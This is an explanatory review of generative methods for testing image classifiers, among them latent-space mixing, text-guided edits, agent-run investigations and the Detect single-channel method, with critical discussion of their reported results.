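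Another experiment tested whether these failures differ from those that tiny pixel changes cause. Adversarial training makes a classifier more resistant to pixel changes by training it on the most damaging ones. Dunn and colleagues ran two ResNet-50 classifiers trained this way on tests made for other classifiers. The two correctly classified 56% and 53% of the pixel tests made for EfficientNet-B4, but only 27% and 24% of the generator's tests for the same model. The gap was smaller for tests made for an ordinary ResNet-50, with 36% and 32% correct on the pixel tests and 25% and 22% on the generator's.

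They concluded that the two kinds of test reveal different faults, since training that largely fixed one had not fixed the other. The pixel tests for EfficientNet-B4 do seem to have had little effect, because the two classifiers score only about 58% and 55% on ordinary ImageNet photos. But the generator's changes were also much larger, which could make them harder for any classifier. In a sample of 1,000, all of them exceeded the usual pixel limits. Some pictures presumably also no longer matched their original label, so a classifier that named the new content correctly would have been counted as wrong.

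The 2020 study provides better evidence of a difference between ordinary and adversarially trained classifiers. Dunn and colleagues measured the average size of the change needed to produce a chosen wrong answer. In the generator's last six layers, which control fine detail, an ordinary ResNet-50 needed a change of 7.4, while two adversarially trained ones needed 141 and 102. In the first six layers, the ordinary classifier needed 89 and the other two needed 33 and 29. Training the classifiers to resist pixel changes had made them more fragile to changes in shapes and objects. The researchers suggested that these classifiers ignore fine texture and depend more on coarse features, some of which are also unreliable. On handwritten digits, the training did not affect resistance to coarse changes.

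### Mimicry: mixing two classes until the classifier hesitates

A tester can look for images where the classifier gives its top classes nearly equal probabilities, rather than for confident errors. *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) introduces Mimicry, a tool that generates such boundary tests with a conditional StyleGAN. Mimicry needs only the classifier's output probabilities, whereas the method of Dunn and colleagues also needs gradients from inside the network.

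1. Generate a picture of the starting class, say a handwritten 5, and keep its vector w₀ from the space W. If the classifier does not call it a 5, draw another.
2. Find the classifier's second most likely answer, say 6, and generate a picture of that class with the vector w₁.
3. Mix the two vectors layer by layer. Each layer receives κw₀ + (1 − κ)w₁, with its own weight κ between 0 and 1.
4. Try many sets of weights, keep the best, vary them and repeat.

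The search scores each mixture by

|p₁ − p₂| / (p₁ + p₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two classes. The score is 0 when they are equal. Probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2 give 0.56, while 0.48 and 0.46 give 0.02. A second score favours weights that differ from those already tried, which helps the search avoid getting stuck. The target class can also change during the search if another boundary turns out to be closer.

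Weißl and colleagues tested Mimicry on five image datasets, allowing 15,000 classifier predictions per boundary test. Mimicry usually came closer than two older tools to an even split between two classes, especially on complex images. It also stayed near the intended boundary. On ten ImageNet classes, the starting class dropped out of the classifier's top two in 7% of Mimicry's tests, compared with 59% for Sinvad, an older tool that adds random noise to a latent vector.

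A picture halfway between a 5 and a 6 may also look ambiguous to people, in which case the classifier should have low confidence. In a study by Weißl and colleagues, people recognised the starting class in 46% of the digit tests and the target class in 42%. On ImageNet, they recognised some class in 71% of the pictures but the starting class in only 19%.

Even when the original label is still correct, a misclassification does not identify the feature that caused it. Suppose a mixture of a car and a truck changes the vehicle's shape, its colour and the background, and the classifier switches to "truck". Any one of these changes, or any combination of them, could be responsible. The mixing weights narrow this down a little, because the first layers control shape and the last ones colour, but each layer still affects many attributes. Chen and colleagues also criticise Mimicry for changing the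 whole latent vector, so that relevant and irrelevant features change together. Their own tool, Detect, edits one feature at a time, but they mainly compared Mimicry with a simplified version of Detect that changes every channel it finds the classifier to be sensitive to.

### Realistic pictures with the wrong label

A generated test image may be invalid, meaning that people cannot recognise any of the task's classes in it, or it may be a valid image of a different class. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, measured both problems with 220 human assessors. They ran five tools on handwritten digits, photographed house numbers and ImageNet photos. The seeds were all images of the digit 5 for the first two collections and of pizza for ImageNet. Two people judged each generated image, and Riccio and Tonella discarded those on which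 the two assessors disagreed.

The table shows three of the tools. DLFuzz adds slight noise to the pixels, and Feature Perturbations changes a generator's early layers, using Dunn and colleagues' technique. The second figure in each cell is the share of valid pictures that kept their label.

| Tool | Handwritten digits | House numbers | Pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLFuzz | 100% valid, 99% kept label | 96% valid, 50% kept label | 100% valid, 95% kept label |
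| Sinvad | 100% valid, 58% kept label | 90% valid, 9% kept label | 60% valid, 83% kept label |
| Feature Perturbations | 99% valid, 54% kept label | 81% valid, 46% kept label | 100% valid, 100% kept label |

The latent-space tools generated convincing digits, but these often no longer matched their original labels. In most of Sinvad's house-number tests, the classifier may therefore have been right to change its answer. The edits probably don't account for all the mismatches, because DLFuzz barely alters a picture and half of its house-number images still lost their labels. Those photos are small and blurry, and people may misread them even before any edit. The pizza results come from only 20 pictures per tool.

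Software cannot yet replace the human judges. Riccio and Tonella also tried two automatic checkers, which reject a picture if a network trained on the original collection reconstructs it badly. The checkers' results matched human judgments 78% of the time, but they accepted every Sinvad picture of "pizza", including those in which people saw no real object. They also test only whether a picture resembles the collection, so a flawless 6 passes even if it was made by altering a 5.

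Better generators help with some kinds of pictures. In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) ran the same search with variational autoencoders (VAEs), GANs and the diffusion model Stable Diffusion. The search adds random noise to a latent vector, keeps the versions that most reduce the classifier's confidence in the right answer, and combines them. Each generator started with 100 seeds, and 364 people judged the results. The table covers the larger of two starting step sizes. It gives the number of failures that two people agreed were valid and still showed the original class, out of all the failures found.

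| Pictures | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 36 of 99 | 42 of 96 | 12 of 87 |
| House numbers | 8 of 66 | 15 of 83 | 4 of 95 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photos of animals and vehicles) | 4 of 39 | 5 of 69 | 37 of 87 |
| Teddy bears | 9 of 14 | 23 of 85 | 46 of 87 |
| Pizza | 15 of 25 | 44 of 99 | 63 of 73 |

The diffusion model did best on the photographs of objects and worst on the digits. Altogether, only 363 of the 1,104 failures (33%) were confirmed as classifier mistakes. A starting step ten times smaller raised the share only to 38%. A tool's raw failure count can therefore be about three times the number of mistakes that people would confirm.

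### Flaws that come from the generator

A classifier may also react to flaws in a generated picture that are unrelated to the edit. Maryam and colleagues provide some evidence of this in their record of how the classifiers handled the seeds before the search began. The CIFAR-10 classifier, which had an accuracy of 86%, correctly classified 87 of the diffusion model's 100 seeds but only 69 of the GAN's. The VAE's seeds were real test photos that it had compressed and reconstructed, and the classifier recognised only 39 of them. A different classifier recognised 14 of the VAE's 100 reconstructed photos of teddy bears.

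These figures do not show whether the classifier reacted to blur and other flaws or whether the pictures no longer showed the right class. Nobody asked people about the unedited seeds.

In their 2020 study, Dunn and colleagues asked people to judge the seed images and found that classifiers can also err by assigning a class that people do not see. The researchers had kept only BigGAN pictures that the classifier assigned to the intended class. In an average run, the judges rejected 53 of 192 because they did not see that class. The classifiers apparently responded to traces of an object that were not enough for a person to recognize it. A search that starts from such a picture cannot show much about errors on real photographs.

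In 2021, Dunn and colleagues responded to the general worry about realism by arguing that a test picture need only be recognisable. If a classifier correctly labels an unrealistic palace but switches to "castle" when clouds appear, its reasoning is faulty. This is a good reply for flaws that both pictures share, since those flaws cannot explain the change in label. It does not cover flaws the edit introduces. If adding clouds also distorts the towers, the classifier may have reacted to the distortion. The reply also does not help if the edited picture really looks like a castle.

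### Trading variety for quality

StyleGAN has a simple control for reducing such flaws, called truncation. It pulls a latent vector w towards the average vector w̄:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄).

At ψ = 1 the vector doesn't change. At ψ = 0.5 it moves halfway to the average, so if one entry of w is 6 and the average is 2, the new value is 4. Vectors near the average tend to produce cleaner pictures, but the pictures also become more alike.

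Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, measured this trade-off with Mimicry's generators. For each setting they collected 25 boundary tests, and two people decided whether each was a valid example of its class. The researchers measured variety by the perceptual distance LPIPS, where higher values mean more varied tests.

| Pictures | No truncation | ψ = 0.6 | ψ = 0.5 |
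|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 11 of 25 valid, variety 0.194 | 20 of 25 valid, variety 0.152 | 17 of 25 valid, variety 0.143 |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 23 of 25 valid, variety 0.240 | 24 of 25 valid, variety 0.166 | 25 of 25 valid, variety 0.170 |
| CIFAR-10 | 13 of 25 valid, variety 0.424 | 17 of 25 valid, variety 0.383 | 16 of 25 valid, variety 0.338 |

Moderate truncation nearly doubled the number of valid digit tests and reduced their variety by about a fifth. Stronger truncation brought no clear gain. With only 25 pictures per setting and two judges, a difference of two or three pictures means little.

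The loss of variety from truncation may matter more when testing which features a classifier uses than when counting its failures. Truncation may leave fewer of the unusual combinations, such as a younger person with glasses, that distinguish classifier A from classifier B.

Merabishvili and colleagues also tried choosing ψ separately for each seed, lowering it only until the picture became acceptable. On digits, this required 161 seeds instead of 504 to fill the quota of 25 tests, and 15 of the 25 were valid. It made little difference on CIFAR-10. In another variant, they searched by truncation alone, lowering ψ until the classifier changed its answer. They favour mixing two classes in their abstract but call the truncation search more efficient in their results section. Their data support neither as a general rule, since truncation alone produced the most valid failures per seed on clothing,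 but the best mixing settings did better on digits and CIFAR-10.

### LATTE: one step towards another class

Mimicry's repeated mixing and scoring takes time. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (Duan, Dwyer and Yang, 2026) presents LATTE, a tool that replaces the search with a single step. LATTE uses a VQ-VAE, an autoencoder that compresses a picture into vectors and replaces each vector with the closest entry in a learned list.

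For each seed z, LATTE picks an anchor a, the latent code of a real picture from another class. It moves part of the way along the straight line between them,

z′ = z + (E/10)(a − z),

then replaces the result with the nearest entries from the list and turns it back into a picture. The default is E = 3, or 30% of the way. Different anchors send the same seed in different directions, and the classifier's answers play no part in choosing the step.

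On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, Duan and colleagues counted 6,284 failures for LATTE, 5,429 for Mimicry and 815 for Sinvad. LATTE took 51 seconds and Mimicry took 198. They describe the budget both as 10,000 tests per seed and as 10,000 in total, so the failure rate is uncertain. They also report two counts for one digit classifier at the same setting, 2,875 and over 4,300.

LATTE counts every changed answer as a failure, and nobody checked whether the original labels still applied. Duan and colleagues instead used the image network DINOv2 to measure how far each test had moved from its seed. LATTE's tests stayed closer to their seeds than those of the other tools, but even a small change can alter the correct answer, since one short stroke can turn a 3 into an 8. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that a changed answer is not necessarily an error and treat it as a sign that the classifier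 is too sensitive. That interpretation also assumes that the correct answer has stayed the same, but it had often changed in the tests that people checked in the earlier studies.

A second version of the test compares two classifiers, so it does not need a correct answer. Duan and colleagues took two networks that read house numbers with 96.2% and 95.6% accuracy, and chose seeds on which they agreed. After one step towards an anchor, the networks disagreed on 4,991 of 10,000 pictures. When a picture shows one clear digit, at least one of them must be wrong. The networks therefore behaved very differently despite their similar accuracy, although some of the pictures may have been ambiguous. The count does not show which features caused the disagreements, because a step towards another picture can change every attribute in which the two pictures differ.

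## Edits written in words and run by agents, 2023 to 2026

A tester who describes an edit in words at least knows what the edit was meant to do, unlike one who uses LATTE. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, made such edits practical. It turns pictures and texts into vectors, and OpenAI trained it to place a picture's vector close to its caption's. With CLIP, a tester can type "a face with bangs" instead of collecting thousands of labelled faces.

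### From a phrase to a set of style channels

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis*, used CLIP to steer StyleGAN2. To get a direction for glasses, they subtract one text vector from another:

Δt = CLIP("a face with eyeglasses") − CLIP("a face").

A matrix M then converts this text direction into a change in StyleSpace, Δs = MΔt. The matrix comes from changing the style channels one at a time and recording how CLIP's vector for the picture changes. Channels that would barely change stay fixed.

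The tester supplies a list of attributes, and the edited picture is

G(s + w₁Δs₁/‖Δs₁‖ + w₂Δs₂/‖Δs₂‖ + …).

A search adjusts the weights w, within a limit, to reduce the sum of three terms. The first is low when the classifier's prediction flips, and the second is low when the picture keeps its overall structure. The third penalises any change in CLIP's output for the attribute that the classifier is supposed to detect. Without the third term, the search could flip a glasses detector's prediction by removing the glasses from the picture.

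Luo and colleagues measure a classifier's sensitivity to one attribute by searching over only that attribute's weight and averaging the change in the classifier's probability over many pictures. Their cat-or-dog classifier was most sensitive to green eyes and vertical pupils, which are typical of cats. Their glasses classifier was most sensitive to bushy eyebrows, perhaps because eyebrows sit next to the frames.

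Luo and colleagues checked the method on classifiers with a known bias. One was an age classifier trained on 10,000 young people with bangs, 10,000 older people without, and only 100 people from each of the other two combinations. The method identified bangs as the most influential attribute. It did so again with AttGAN, a generator trained on 15 labelled attributes, but the other attributes had less effect than with StyleGAN2. Luo and colleagues think AttGAN separates attributes better. If so, some of the smaller sensitivities measured with StyleGAN2 were side effects of the edits.

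Luo and colleagues also measured side effects. They edited each attribute in turn in 1,000 pictures and recorded how much CLIP's score changed for every attribute on the list. The resulting matrix has a column for each edit and a row for each attribute measured, so if every edit changed only its intended attribute, only the diagonal entries would be nonzero. In most cases, the intended attribute changed most. A tester can use the matrix to look up how much editing one attribute affects another. They presumed that CLIP was free of bias, but they used it both to determine the edits and to measure their effects, so the matrix can miss any change that CLIP does not register.

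Human judgements provide some independent support. Two groups, 34 people in all, agreed that the original label still fit the edited picture in 91% and 94% of cases for faces. For cats and dogs, the figures were 88% and 90%.

How fragile a classifier appears depends on which attributes the tester edits. Combined edits to five attributes flipped the age classifier's answer for 62% of pictures, and adding beards, smiling and lipstick raised this to 91%. After retraining on edited pictures, the classifier kept its answer in 97% of short searches for an edit that would flip it, up from 20%, while its accuracy on CelebA stayed at about 86%. The retraining and the test used the same kind of edit, so this is only weak evidence that the classifier would resist other changes.

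### Pictures on which two classifiers disagree most

A tester comparing two classifiers may not know which attributes to list. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, let the classifiers guide the search instead. They used Stable Diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by a numerical version of a text prompt. In the variant they chose, the same noise and the same text numbers always produce the same picture x. It is therefore possible to calculate how a small change to either would affect a classifier's output. For two classifiers f and g and a class y, the search adjusts the noise and the text numbers to maximise

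p_f(y | x) − p_g(y | x).

The difference is 0.05 if the classifiers give the class probabilities of 0.95 and 0.90, and 0.8 if they give it 0.90 and 0.10. For the hypothetical classifiers A and B, with "glasses" as the class, the search should find an image of a younger person wearing glasses that A labels correctly and B does not.

The search begins with the prompt "a photograph of a" followed by the class name. It then freely changes the numbers that encode this text, so the final picture need not match any phrase a person would write. To discourage invisible adversarial patterns, Augustin and colleagues average each classifier's output over 16 random crops with added noise.

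They first compared an ordinary vision transformer with one trained to resist pixel changes. The pictures that only the second model recognised had kept their shapes but lost most of their texture, and looked like smooth cartoons. This fits Dunn and colleagues' finding that such training makes a classifier depend more on coarse features.

Another comparison was between the ImageNet classifier ConvNeXt and CLIP, which can classify a picture by comparing it with the name of each class. The search found pictures that CLIP systematically misclassified. CLIP classified waffles as "waffle iron", stone bridges as "steel arch bridge", a spoon on a wooden table as "wooden spoon", and the words "space bar" against a starry background as the keyboard key. It seems to have responded to parts of the class name.

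Augustin and colleagues then looked for similar real photos and found many for the bridges and spoons but few for the space bar. ConvNeXt also misclassified some real photos of waffles. CLIP labelled 14% of ImageNet's own test photos of viaducts as steel arch bridges. The generated pictures had therefore led the researchers to an error that also occurs in ordinary photographs, which is much stronger evidence than the pictures alone.

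Most of the other comparisons are selected examples without error rates. In one, ConvNeXt called an empty wine glass a "goblet" and a vision transformer called it "red wine", and neither was right. Each search can also change many things at once, as in Mimicry.

A variant of the method gives tighter control by raising or lowering the activity of one unit inside a classifier while keeping the main object nearly fixed. For a unit linked to the class "fiddler crab", this added or removed sand around the crab. The classifier's confidence changed greatly, even though the crab itself hardly changed.

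### An agent that tests its own explanation

DiG-IN leaves a person to interpret the pictures. Li and colleagues gave that job to an agent called SAIA, built on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It writes short programs that can query the tested classifier, fetch the real photos with the highest scores, generate pictures from text, edit them by written instruction, and describe what a group of pictures has in common. An investigation runs as follows:

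1. The agent looks at some scores and lists attributes that might explain them.
2. It generates or edits pictures to test each one, for instance by changing the colour of a suit, and settles on an explanation.
3. A separate copy of the language model writes ten prompts that should produce high scores if the explanation is right, and ten that should produce low ones. All twenty include the target object.
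4. An image generator draws the pictures, and the tested classifier scores them.
5. If the average scores of the two groups are too close, the agent studies the failures and starts again.

In one run, the agent concluded that a detector favoured teddy bears in educational settings. The new pictures did not support this, because the highest scores went to bears that a child was playing with. The agent therefore turned to child interaction as an explanation. Runs were limited to ten rounds, which cost about $3, but most ended after two to four.

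The fifth step guards against settling on the first plausible explanation, but it relies on pictures from a generator that may be biased. When asked for "a person wearing a tie", the generator almost always drew a man. With few pictures of women for comparison, it was harder to discover that a tie detector relied on the presence of men. Li and colleagues increased the bias in stages until the generator drew only men. The agent still found the dependence every time, but needed more rounds when most pictures showed men. In another test, they replaced half of the agent's prompts with blank ones, and the agent noticed the problem in 80% of the affected trials.

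### 130 detectors with built-in dependencies

To score the agent, Li and colleagues built 130 classifiers with known dependencies, covering 18 categories including colours, materials, settings, and a person's age or gender. One glasses detector is biased towards older wearers, much like classifier B.

A rule simulates these dependencies. An ordinary object detector first looks for the object, such as a bird, and if it finds none, the output is a low random score. If it finds one, a second model checks for the attribute, such as a beach. The rule keeps the detector's score if the attribute is present and discounts it by a factor α if it is absent. Li and colleagues call α a multiplier but also state that a larger α means stronger reliance, which is consistent only if the rule multiplies the score by 1 − α. In that case, a bird that scores 0.8 on a beach would score 0.08 elsewhere when α is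 0.9, and 0.4 when α is 0.5.

SAIA's explanations predicted the detectors' scores better with each round, and better than those of a similar agent without the self-check. The advantage was moderate. For strong dependencies, GPT-4 rated SAIA's description closer to the true rule than each of three alternatives in about 60% of comparisons (50% would mean no difference). SAIA did worse on unusual rules, such as a glasses detector that gives younger wearers higher scores. Li and colleagues suspect that the language model's prior assumptions limited what the agent tried.

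Another ten detectors depended on two attributes. Five needed both for a full score, and the other five needed either one. The agent identified both attributes in four of the first five detectors but in only one of the second five. Without the self-check, it never found both.

The second kind is harder for a reason that applies to any test that changes one attribute at a time. Consider two bench detectors that depend on wood and beaches:

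| Picture | Needs both attributes | Needs either attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Wooden bench on a beach | Full score | Full score |
| Wooden bench in a city | Discounted | Full score |
| Metal bench on a beach | Discounted | Full score |
| Metal bench in a city | Discounted | Discounted |

Changing either attribute alone in the image of the wooden bench on a beach lowers the first detector's score but doesn't affect the second's. A tester who starts there would conclude that the second detector ignores both attributes. Starting from the metal bench in a city shows that it responds to both. Li and colleagues suggest that the agent stopped looking once it had found one attribute. That can explain only part of the result, because the agent found neither attribute in three of the five cases. For the bench detector, it settled on traditional park benches in natural settings.

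With a simulated rule, the correct answer is known, but the problem is easier than with a trained network. A network can learn a dependence that is weak, varies between pictures, or mixes with several others. The faults that Dunn and colleagues planted by biased training were closer to these learned dependences. Most of the benchmark's detectors use the second model to check for a written description, so the benchmark contains only attributes that people can put into words. It cannot test whether an agent would find a feature that has no name.

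### Teachers, scientists and pedestrians

Li and colleagues also ran the agent on two trained models, CLIP and the object detector YOLOv8, then selected real photos with and without the attributes the agent had named. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the average score with the attribute and without it. CLIP's scores measure similarity between picture and text, and YOLOv8's measure detection confidence, so the two models' scores are not comparable.

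| Model and target | Attribute found | Generated pictures | Real photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | Classroom | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | Traditional laboratory | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| YOLOv8, biker | Seen from behind or at 45 degrees | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | Crosswalk | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

The gaps in the real photos have the same direction as those in the generated ones in every row, though the gap for teachers shrinks to 0.02. The gap for pedestrians is large and would matter in a car, which also has to detect people who cross away from a crosswalk. But the real-photo results are averages over different photos, not matched pairs. Photos with a crosswalk may also show people closer to the camera or in better light, and the comparison cannot separate those effects from the effect of the crosswalk.

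The crosswalk is a spurious feature for detecting pedestrians. It is less clear whether the classroom is spurious, since it may be the only visible sign that an adult is a teacher. Li and colleagues leave such judgements to whoever uses the model. Whether or not the classroom is spurious, the result is a problem for Luo and colleagues' method, which uses CLIP's scores to measure side effects, because CLIP's score for one attribute can depend on something else in the picture.

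### Searching with nothing but output probabilities

DiG-IN needs gradients from inside both classifiers, and SAIA's toolkit includes a collection of real photos. Companies often offer a classifier only as an online service that returns probabilities. In *UNBOX*, Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues (2026) designed a search for this case. It starts from the prompt "a picture of a random object", generates a picture and reads the probability of the target class. A program turns the recent trend in that probability into a written instruction, such as to keep making small adjustments or to try a different subject. One language-model agent uses the instruction to suggest changes to the prompt, and another rewrites the prompt.

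High-scoring prompts may contain words that contribute nothing. UNBOX therefore generates a separate picture from each word and keeps the five words that score highest. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the class "snorkel" responded more to water, waves and marine animals than to the snorkel. In a vision transformer, the class "space bar" responded to scenes of typing, whether or not the key was visible.

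Carnemolla and colleagues scored the words for 30 classes partly by their similarity to the class name. UNBOX reached 0.64 for ResNet-50 and 0.49 for the transformer. CLIP-Dissect, which needs the classifier's weights and a set of photos, reached 0.77 and 0.27. Similarity to the class name is an odd measure for a search for shortcuts, because it would lower the score of a correct report that the classifier uses water to identify snorkels. Carnemolla and colleagues acknowledge that a low score may reflect a biased classifier.

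Carnemolla and colleagues ran a more useful check by testing whether the words could help repair a classifier. On Waterbirds, a collection in which water birds mostly appear against water and land birds against land, a variant of the search picked out "water" and "branch". They used these words to find training photos that broke the pattern, then retrained the classifier to do well on them. Accuracy on the lowest-scoring group of birds rose from 62.6% to 88.6%, close to the 89.9% that the same training achieves with correct group labels. Unlike the search, the repair required training photos.

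UNBOX can fail when the relevant feature is hard to describe. For the class "howler monkey", many ImageNet photos show dense foliage with subtle textures, and rewording the prompt barely changed the probability. Each step of the search also takes about 15 seconds on two high-end graphics processors, so running the maximum of 1,000 steps would take around four hours for one class.

### Text edits compared with latent channels

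Text edits can be applied to scenes that a face generator cannot draw. A StyleGAN trained on portraits could not have revealed the link between pedestrians and crosswalks. But text edits test only the features that a person or model names. In Luo and colleagues' method the tester lists the features, and in SAIA the agent does. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) instead turns the tested vision-language model's explanation of its answer into image edits, then checks whether the answer changes. This can expose a false explanation, but features that the explanation leaves out may go untested.

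Researchers can test a latent channel without first naming the feature it controls. This is how StylEx found that a classifier for low haemoglobin responded to eyeliner, a feature that an agent working from medical knowledge would have had little reason to propose. However, latent channels can reveal only features that the generator has learned to produce.

Written instructions also give less control over the rest of the picture. An instruction-based editor regenerates the whole image, even if the instruction concerns only a hat. *Seeing the Edit* (2026) found that this leaves a trace of the editor throughout the image. Detectors trained on one editor's output scored 93 to 100 on its edits, on a scale where 50 is guessing, but only 41 to 70 on another editor's versions of the same photos, because they had learned to recognise the editor. A tested classifier might also react to such a trace,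 and the tester would then wrongly attribute the change in its output to the hat.

One remedy is to add control edits that should not affect the prediction. In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026), editing the evidence that a model had cited shifted its prediction as expected 66.7% of the time, compared with 46.1% for random edits and 49.1% for irrelevant ones. Without these controls, the effect of editing the cited evidence would seem much larger than it is.

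Like GANs, text-guided generators tend to produce familiar combinations, but testers need unusual ones. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports trouble producing clear pictures of unusual cases, such as animals with the wrong number of legs, although some pictures were rejected only because they were ambiguous or poor in quality.

Some recent work tries to combine the two approaches. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026) and its successor, *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026), take the vector that a large pretrained vision model computes for a picture and split it into components. A tester can then change a component and generate a new picture without describing the edit in words, using a model trained on far more than faces. As with style channels, the tester would have to check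 whether each component controls only one attribute.

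## Testing one feature at a time: the Detect method of January 2026

Chen and colleagues built Detect to find a classifier's failures by changing one attribute at a time. Failure searches such as Mimicry change many attributes at once, while audits such as StylEx change one at a time but are not designed to find failures. Detect looks for single style channels in StyleGAN2 that affect the tested classifier, separates those that matter for the task from those that should not matter, and generates different tests for each group. All three researchers had also worked on Mimicry, the main method they compared Detect with.

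### Three definitions and two rules

The definitions concern pairs of pictures, x and x′, that differ only in a feature φ. Let y(x) be the correct label of x, F(x) the classifier's logit and τ a threshold. In slightly simplified notation:

- φ is task-relevant if y(x) ≠ y(x′) for at least one pair.
- φ is task-irrelevant if y(x) = y(x′) for every pair.
- φ is spurious if it is task-irrelevant and |F(x) − F(x′)| > τ for at least one pair.

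Eyebrow height is task-irrelevant for a glasses classifier, and it is also spurious if raising the eyebrows shifts the logit past the threshold on at least one face.

The first two definitions lead to two rules for judging a test. When an edit changes only a task-irrelevant feature, the picture keeps its label, so the classifier's output should stay about the same. A large shift is a failure, which Chen and colleagues call a lack of robustness, even though nobody has labelled the new picture.

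That rule cannot work for a task-relevant feature, because the edit may change the correct label. For these features, Detect looks for boundary tests and then determines the correct label for each. If the classifier's label is wrong, Chen and colleagues call this a lack of generalisation.

### Ranking 9,088 channels

Detect starts with a random face from a StyleGAN2 generator. Chen and colleagues took the official model, trained on the Flickr portraits in FFHQ, and briefly fine-tuned it on a few thousand CelebA images. They preferred this to a generator trained only on the classifier's own data because the larger collection contains more kinds of variation. They set the truncation parameter ψ to 0.7.

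The face has 9,088 style values. StylEx's search edits every channel on every picture, whereas Detect first estimates which channels are worth editing. The sensitivity of channel c is the slope of the logit with respect to that channel's value:

α_c = ∂F(G(s)) / ∂s_c.

If the program can access the internals of the classifier and the generator, it can compute the slopes for all channels with a single backward pass through both networks. SmoothGrad, a common refinement, repeats the calculation on slightly altered inputs, ten in this case, and averages the results to reduce the influence of slopes that are steep at only one point.

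If the classifier's inside is hidden, Detect can estimate each slope by nudging the channel by a small amount Δ:

α_c ≈ [F(G(s + Δe_c)) − F(G(s))] / Δ,

where e_c is a vector with a 1 for channel c and 0 everywhere else. If a nudge of 0.5 raises the logit from 5.00 to 5.15, the slope is 0.3. This method, called finite differences, has to generate and classify a new picture for every channel.

Chen and colleagues compared the three methods on 50 faces. They edited the channels that each method ranked highest and measured how far the logit fell.

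| Ranking method | Average fall in the logit | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.506 | 5.5 seconds |
| SmoothGrad | 0.581 | 5.8 seconds |
| Finite differences | 0.062 | 139.5 seconds |

Detect uses SmoothGrad, although it only slightly outperformed the plain gradient. The drops after the edits had a standard deviation of 1.287, more than twice their average, so many edits probably had little effect while a few had a large one.

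The poor result for finite differences is surprising, because the method estimates the same slope as the gradient. The nudge may have been the wrong size. Rounding errors can distort the estimate if the nudge is very small, and a large nudge measures the slope over too wide a range. The result means that Detect works much less well on a classifier that a company offers only as an online service, because users can't compute its gradient.

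Most of the edits that lowered the logit by more than 1 involved the generator's early layers. Detect therefore keeps the 15 most sensitive channels in each coarse or middle layer and the top five in each of the finest layers. This leaves at most a few hundred channels per face. It also gives features such as shape more chances to appear in the results than features such as colour, because Detect keeps fewer channels from the fine layers.

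### A fixed step and a 40% threshold

Detect then edits the remaining channels one at a time. For a classifier with a single logit, the change to channel c is

δ = −ε · sign(α_c) · sign(F),

where ε is the step size, which Chen and colleagues set to 10. The signs ensure that the step moves the logit towards zero. If the logit is positive and rises with the channel, the channel goes down by 10. If the logit is negative and rises with the channel, the channel goes up by 10. A classifier with one logit per class needs only −ε · sign(α_c), since the aim is always to lower the logit of the predicted class.

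Detect records a channel as influential for that face if the logit falls by more than 40%, so τ = 0.4|F|.

In an invented example, a classifier gives a face with glasses a logit of 5.0, so the threshold is 0.4 × 5.0 = 2.0. One channel controls eyebrow height and has a slope of 0.3, so the step is −10. The edited face gets a logit of 2.6, a fall of 2.4. A constant slope would have produced a fall of 3.0, but the slope decreases along the way. The fall still exceeds the threshold, so the channel is influential. If the glasses look the same in both pictures, the channel counts as spurious.

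The classifier is still correct here, since a logit of 2.6 means "glasses" with a probability of 93% instead of 99%. The same fall would change the answer for a face that started at 2.0, so the test can reveal a weakness before it causes an error. But the number of spurious features does not measure how often a classifier is wrong, because it could have many of them and still answer correctly on almost every picture.

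A percentage threshold helps when comparing two glasses classifiers. If one classifier's logits are all twice as large as the other's, its drops in logit and its threshold are twice as large too. The rule is less sound for classifiers with one logit per class. Adding 10 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but raises the threshold for a positive logit by 4.

The fixed step is harder to defend. Chen and colleagues argue that style values stay within stable ranges, and they chose 10 because it produced visible changes without obvious flaws. But some channels vary more than others. The StylEx study of medical classifiers moved each channel by four standard deviations, so the step depended on how much that channel varies. A step of 10 may be extreme for a channel that varies little, and that channel could then seem influential only because the edit was so large.

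Because Detect changes one channel at a time, it can also miss a feature when another one is enough for a high score, the same problem that the bench detectors revealed.

### A vision-language model as judge

Detect uses a vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images, to decide whether an influential channel is task-relevant. The model receives the original face, the edited face and a third image that marks where they differ. It is instructed to answer whether glasses have appeared or disappeared and to ignore changes in lighting or colour tone. Detect repeats this for several faces edited with the same channel and uses the majority answer.

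Chen and colleagues compared seven such models from Alibaba's Qwen family, Mistral and OpenAI. They recruited 69 people online, who answered 1,069 questions about the same pictures, and discarded 22 submissions that failed attention checks. The models agreed with people more often about whether a single face had glasses than about whether an edit had changed the task attribute. On the glasses question, all but one model agreed with people nearly as often as people agreed with one another. Chen and colleagues chose Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a small model that was among the best on the question about edits and cost less to run than OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

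Other tests give reasons for caution. In *MissingBench-Verified*, Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether vision-language models notice that an object lacks an essential part, such as a bicycle's handlebar. They made 452 edited photographs and showed them to nine models released in 2026. The models reported the missing part in only 40% to 70% of the pictures, while people did so in 98%. Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a close relative of Detect's judge, did so in 29%. It was right on 97% of the original photographs, where the part was present.

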